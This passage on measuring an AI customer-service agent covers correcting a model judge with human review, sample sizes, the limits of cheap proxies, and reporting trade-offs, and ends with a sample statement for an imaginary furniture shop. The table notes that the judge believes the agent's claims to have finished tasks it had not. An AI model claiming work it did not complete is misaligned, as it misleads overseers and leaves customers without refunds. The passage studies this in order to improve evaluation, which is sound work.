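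To compare two systems, the evaluator applies the correction to the difference between their scores. It's usually best to give both systems the same tasks, so that a hard task affects both. In nearly all of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, using different tasks made the result less precise, and in some datasets it more than doubled the variance. A shop can't ask real customers to have the same conversation twice, so it would need people to act out a fixed set of requests with each system.

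Without such pairing, small improvements take many reviews to confirm. With human review alone, the shop would need nearly 1,400 reviewed conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 70%. It should therefore be wary of a reported two-point improvement based on 200 reviewed conversations.

The correction relies on some assumptions that are easy to break:

- The sample must be random. If the reviewers read only conversations that led to complaints, they will find far more failures than usual and the corrected score will be too low.
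- Nobody should have adjusted the judge's instructions to fit the same 200 conversations, because the judge would then agree with the reviewers better there than elsewhere.
- The sample must be large enough. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test gave too many false alarms when the human sample was small, while a test based on randomly reversing the differences was more reliable.

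Reviewers may want to spend more of their time on difficult conversations. One way to find these is to run several model judges and see where they disagree. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of ten labelling tasks in which models agreed less with people on the tasks where they agreed less with each other. An evaluator who picks extra difficult conversations has to give each of them less weight, so that the average still represents all the conversations.

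Even a perfect correction only replaces the judge's opinion with the reviewers'. Reviewers can be inconsistent, like the software maintainers who turned down a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. Random inconsistency makes the estimate less precise, and a bias shared by all the reviewers makes it wrong. Reviewers also can't tell how annoyed a customer was by the fourth request for an order number unless the customer mentioned it.

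A correction for the average may also be wrong for particular groups. If 20 of the 200 sampled conversations involve customers over 70, the standard error for that group is about 11 points. The shop would have to deliberately sample more conversations with these customers to find out whether its agent serves them worse.

### When a cheap proxy is enough

A quick proxy is usually good enough if a mistake would soon become obvious, the team could easily reverse it, and it would mostly affect the team itself. For example, a team can use a nightly test, rather than 200 human reviews, to check whether an update broke the agent completely. A false alarm wastes a programmer's morning, and if the test misses a fault, a later and more careful check can still catch it.

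The same proxy may not be good enough for deciding whether to launch. Suppose the shop believes the judge's 78%, the true figure is 65%, and 10,000 customers a month use the agent. Each month, the agent will mishandle requests from 1,300 more customers than the shop expected. The shop saved its reviewers' time, but these customers will have to wait for refunds and email the shop. They had no say in the choice of proxy and will probably never hear of it.

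The people who develop an evaluation are often not the people who rely on its results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that poor reporting does little harm to the developers of evaluations, but it harms those who use the results to choose a system, regulate it or make scientific claims. Developers also benefit from high scores, so they have little reason to look for a gap that would lower them.

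Comparing a result with another organisation's measurement helps, but it is rarely possible. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. Some of these differences must come from different settings rather than errors or exaggeration. Readers usually can't tell which, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

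Liao and Xiao leave open how to decide when a lower cost justifies a less realistic evaluation. A reasonable starting point is to ask who would be harmed by a wrong decision and whether they would accept the saving if someone explained it to them. A patient relying on an AI system's advice about whether to go to hospital would probably want evidence beyond the system's exam score. Someone using a free app to summarise football news might be content with an evaluation based on word matching.

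### Writing the trade-offs down

Ackerman asked designers to be open about the limits of partial solutions, but researchers often leave such limits out of their papers. Baltes and colleagues cite an analysis of 72 peer-reviewed studies in security and software engineering. Every study had at least one weakness specific to language models, but the studies discussed only 15.7% of those weaknesses.

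Baltes and colleagues give researchers a long checklist that separates requirements from recommendations. *EvalSafetyGap* has a shorter list. Authors should state how to interpret a score, which population it covers, how they ran the test and what decisions the score should inform. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item the builders skipped.

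Reuel and colleagues observe that developers have rarely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, so their own system collects most of the information automatically from existing sources and accepts incomplete entries. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields they looked for, though that figure partly depends on how many fields they chose. Automatic collection works well for settings and version numbers, but it can't find a trade-off that nobody has recorded.

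A half-page statement is short enough for a busy team to write and a manager to read. The example below is for an imaginary furniture shop whose agent had the 2,000 conversations described earlier, assessed by the less reliable judge.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Need | Customers who want to return or exchange something get the right result without having to chase the shop. |
| Proxy | The share of conversations that a model judge passes after reading the transcript. Latest score: 78%. |
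| What it captures | Whether the agent understood the request and appeared to carry it out. |
| What it omits | Whether the refund arrived, how much effort the customer had to make, and anyone who gave up before explaining their request. |
| Likely direction of error | Too high, by about 13 points (plausible range 6 to 20). The judge tends to believe the agent when it claims to have finished a task. |
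| Evidence | Reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen conversations against order records in November 2026. Corrected score: 65% (plausible range 58% to 72%). Nobody has checked the judge on other agents, on earlier versions of this agent, or separately for older customers. |
| Cost saved | About 180 hours of reviewing, at six minutes for each of 1,800 conversations. |
| Who pays if it is wrong | Customers, through late or missing refunds, and the support staff who deal with their complaints. |
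| Decisions it may support | Choosing which conversations staff should read. Calling for a human review if the score falls by 3 points or more. Planning staff numbers, using the corrected score only. |
| Decisions it may not support | Advertising a success rate of 78%. Choosing between this agent and a competitor's. Concluding that an update improved service. Removing the option to speak to a person. |
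| Next check | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the shop changes the agent, the judge or its returns policy. |
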